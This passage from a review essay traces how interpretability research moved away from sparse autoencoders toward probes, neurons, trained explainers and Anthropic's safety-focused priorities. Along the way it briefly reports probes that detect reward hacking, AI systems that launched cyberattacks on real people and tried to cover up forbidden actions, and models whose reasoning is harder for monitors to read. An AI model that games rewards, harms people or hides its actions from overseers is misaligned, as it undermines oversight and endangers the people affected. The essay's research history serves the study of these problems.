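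Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and employs people who work on SAEs, used probes when it already knew what it wanted to find, in line with Google DeepMind's advice. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score. McGrath was a senior author of that work too.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, tested neurons as detectors and steering vectors in open models. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the texts that activate them most, automated descriptions and evidence about what they contribute to the output, so the method needed neither labeled examples nor a trained SAE. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well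 than classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. The detection results suggest that the advantage of labels for detecting a known concept, which was part of Google DeepMind's negative result, isn't limited to comparisons with SAEs.

### Where the effort went

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (December 2025) estimates the number of full-time-equivalent researchers working on each kind of research. The figure for pragmatic work comes from *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page on the review's website.

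| Research area | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Detecting lies and deception | 10–50 |
| Comparing models before and after fine-tuning | 10–30 |

Nine months after Google DeepMind's announcement, more people still seemed to be working on sparse coding than on the pragmatic approach. But these figures are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and the categories overlap. For example, Arb Research lists Gao under both reverse engineering and sparse coding. The figures are also from a single moment, so we can't tell from them whether the number of people working on SAEs was rising or falling.

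The review lists nine people under sparse coding, and four of them (Dan Mossing, Emmanuel Ameisen, Adam Pearce and Jack Lindsey) co-wrote the natural language autoencoder paper that came out the following May. These well-known SAE researchers were working on a different method, though they had not necessarily stopped using SAEs.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team had historically concentrated on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing how models think at other levels of detail. This is stronger evidence than the staffing estimates because it comes from the team itself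 and describes a change over time. It covers only one team, but that team had produced much of the research that made SAEs popular.

Lindsey attributes the shift to several developments. People can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that read activations are therefore more urgently needed. AI systems have also aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs people who can investigate what a model was "thinking" when it did these things.

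### Did the negative results change people's minds?

The dates and stated reasons suggest that the March 2025 result was one influence among several:

| Change | Timing | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach | During 2025 | Poor SAE results on tasks; slow progress in reverse-engineering; newer models with more behavior worth studying |
| Parameter decomposition | First paper in January 2025 | A more direct account of a network's mechanisms |
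| Sparse-weight models | Results in late 2025 | Simpler circuits that pass stricter tests |
| Trained explainers | The two examples above: December 2025 and May 2026 | Methods that improve with more data and computation; explanations people can read directly |
| Neurons | 2026 | Evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than people thought; no need to train an extra tool |
| Anthropic's new priorities | The year to December 2026 | Urgent safety investigations; less readable reasoning |

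Google DeepMind's team is the clearest example of researchers citing the negative results as a reason for changing course, but it gave other reasons too. It wrote that most existing techniques struggled with long chains of reasoning and with models that act on their own, and that it was much easier to have a big impact by studying reasoning models than by doing SAE research. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, that more capable models let researchers study things like evaluation awareness in a way they couldn't a year earlier.

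Parameter decomposition came before the March result, so it can't have been a response to it. Work on trained explainers had also begun by then. In December 2024, Steinhardt and two colleagues had taught a language model to answer questions about activations. The sparse-weight results and the return to neurons came later, but timing alone is weak evidence of influence, and Gao and Cammarata give their own reasons. Anthropic's shift looks mostly like a response to new needs.

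Subhash Kantamneni led the study of 113 datasets in which SAE probes rarely helped, and a year later he was a lead author of the natural language autoencoder paper. His negative results may well have encouraged the change, but the paper's introduction presents the method as a way to make activations readable, not as a remedy for SAEs' poor scores.

Other researchers also influenced Google DeepMind. In its December statement, the team credits Potts, Marks, Steinhardt and others with making many of the same points earlier. Some researchers who seem to have followed the team may therefore have reached the same view first.
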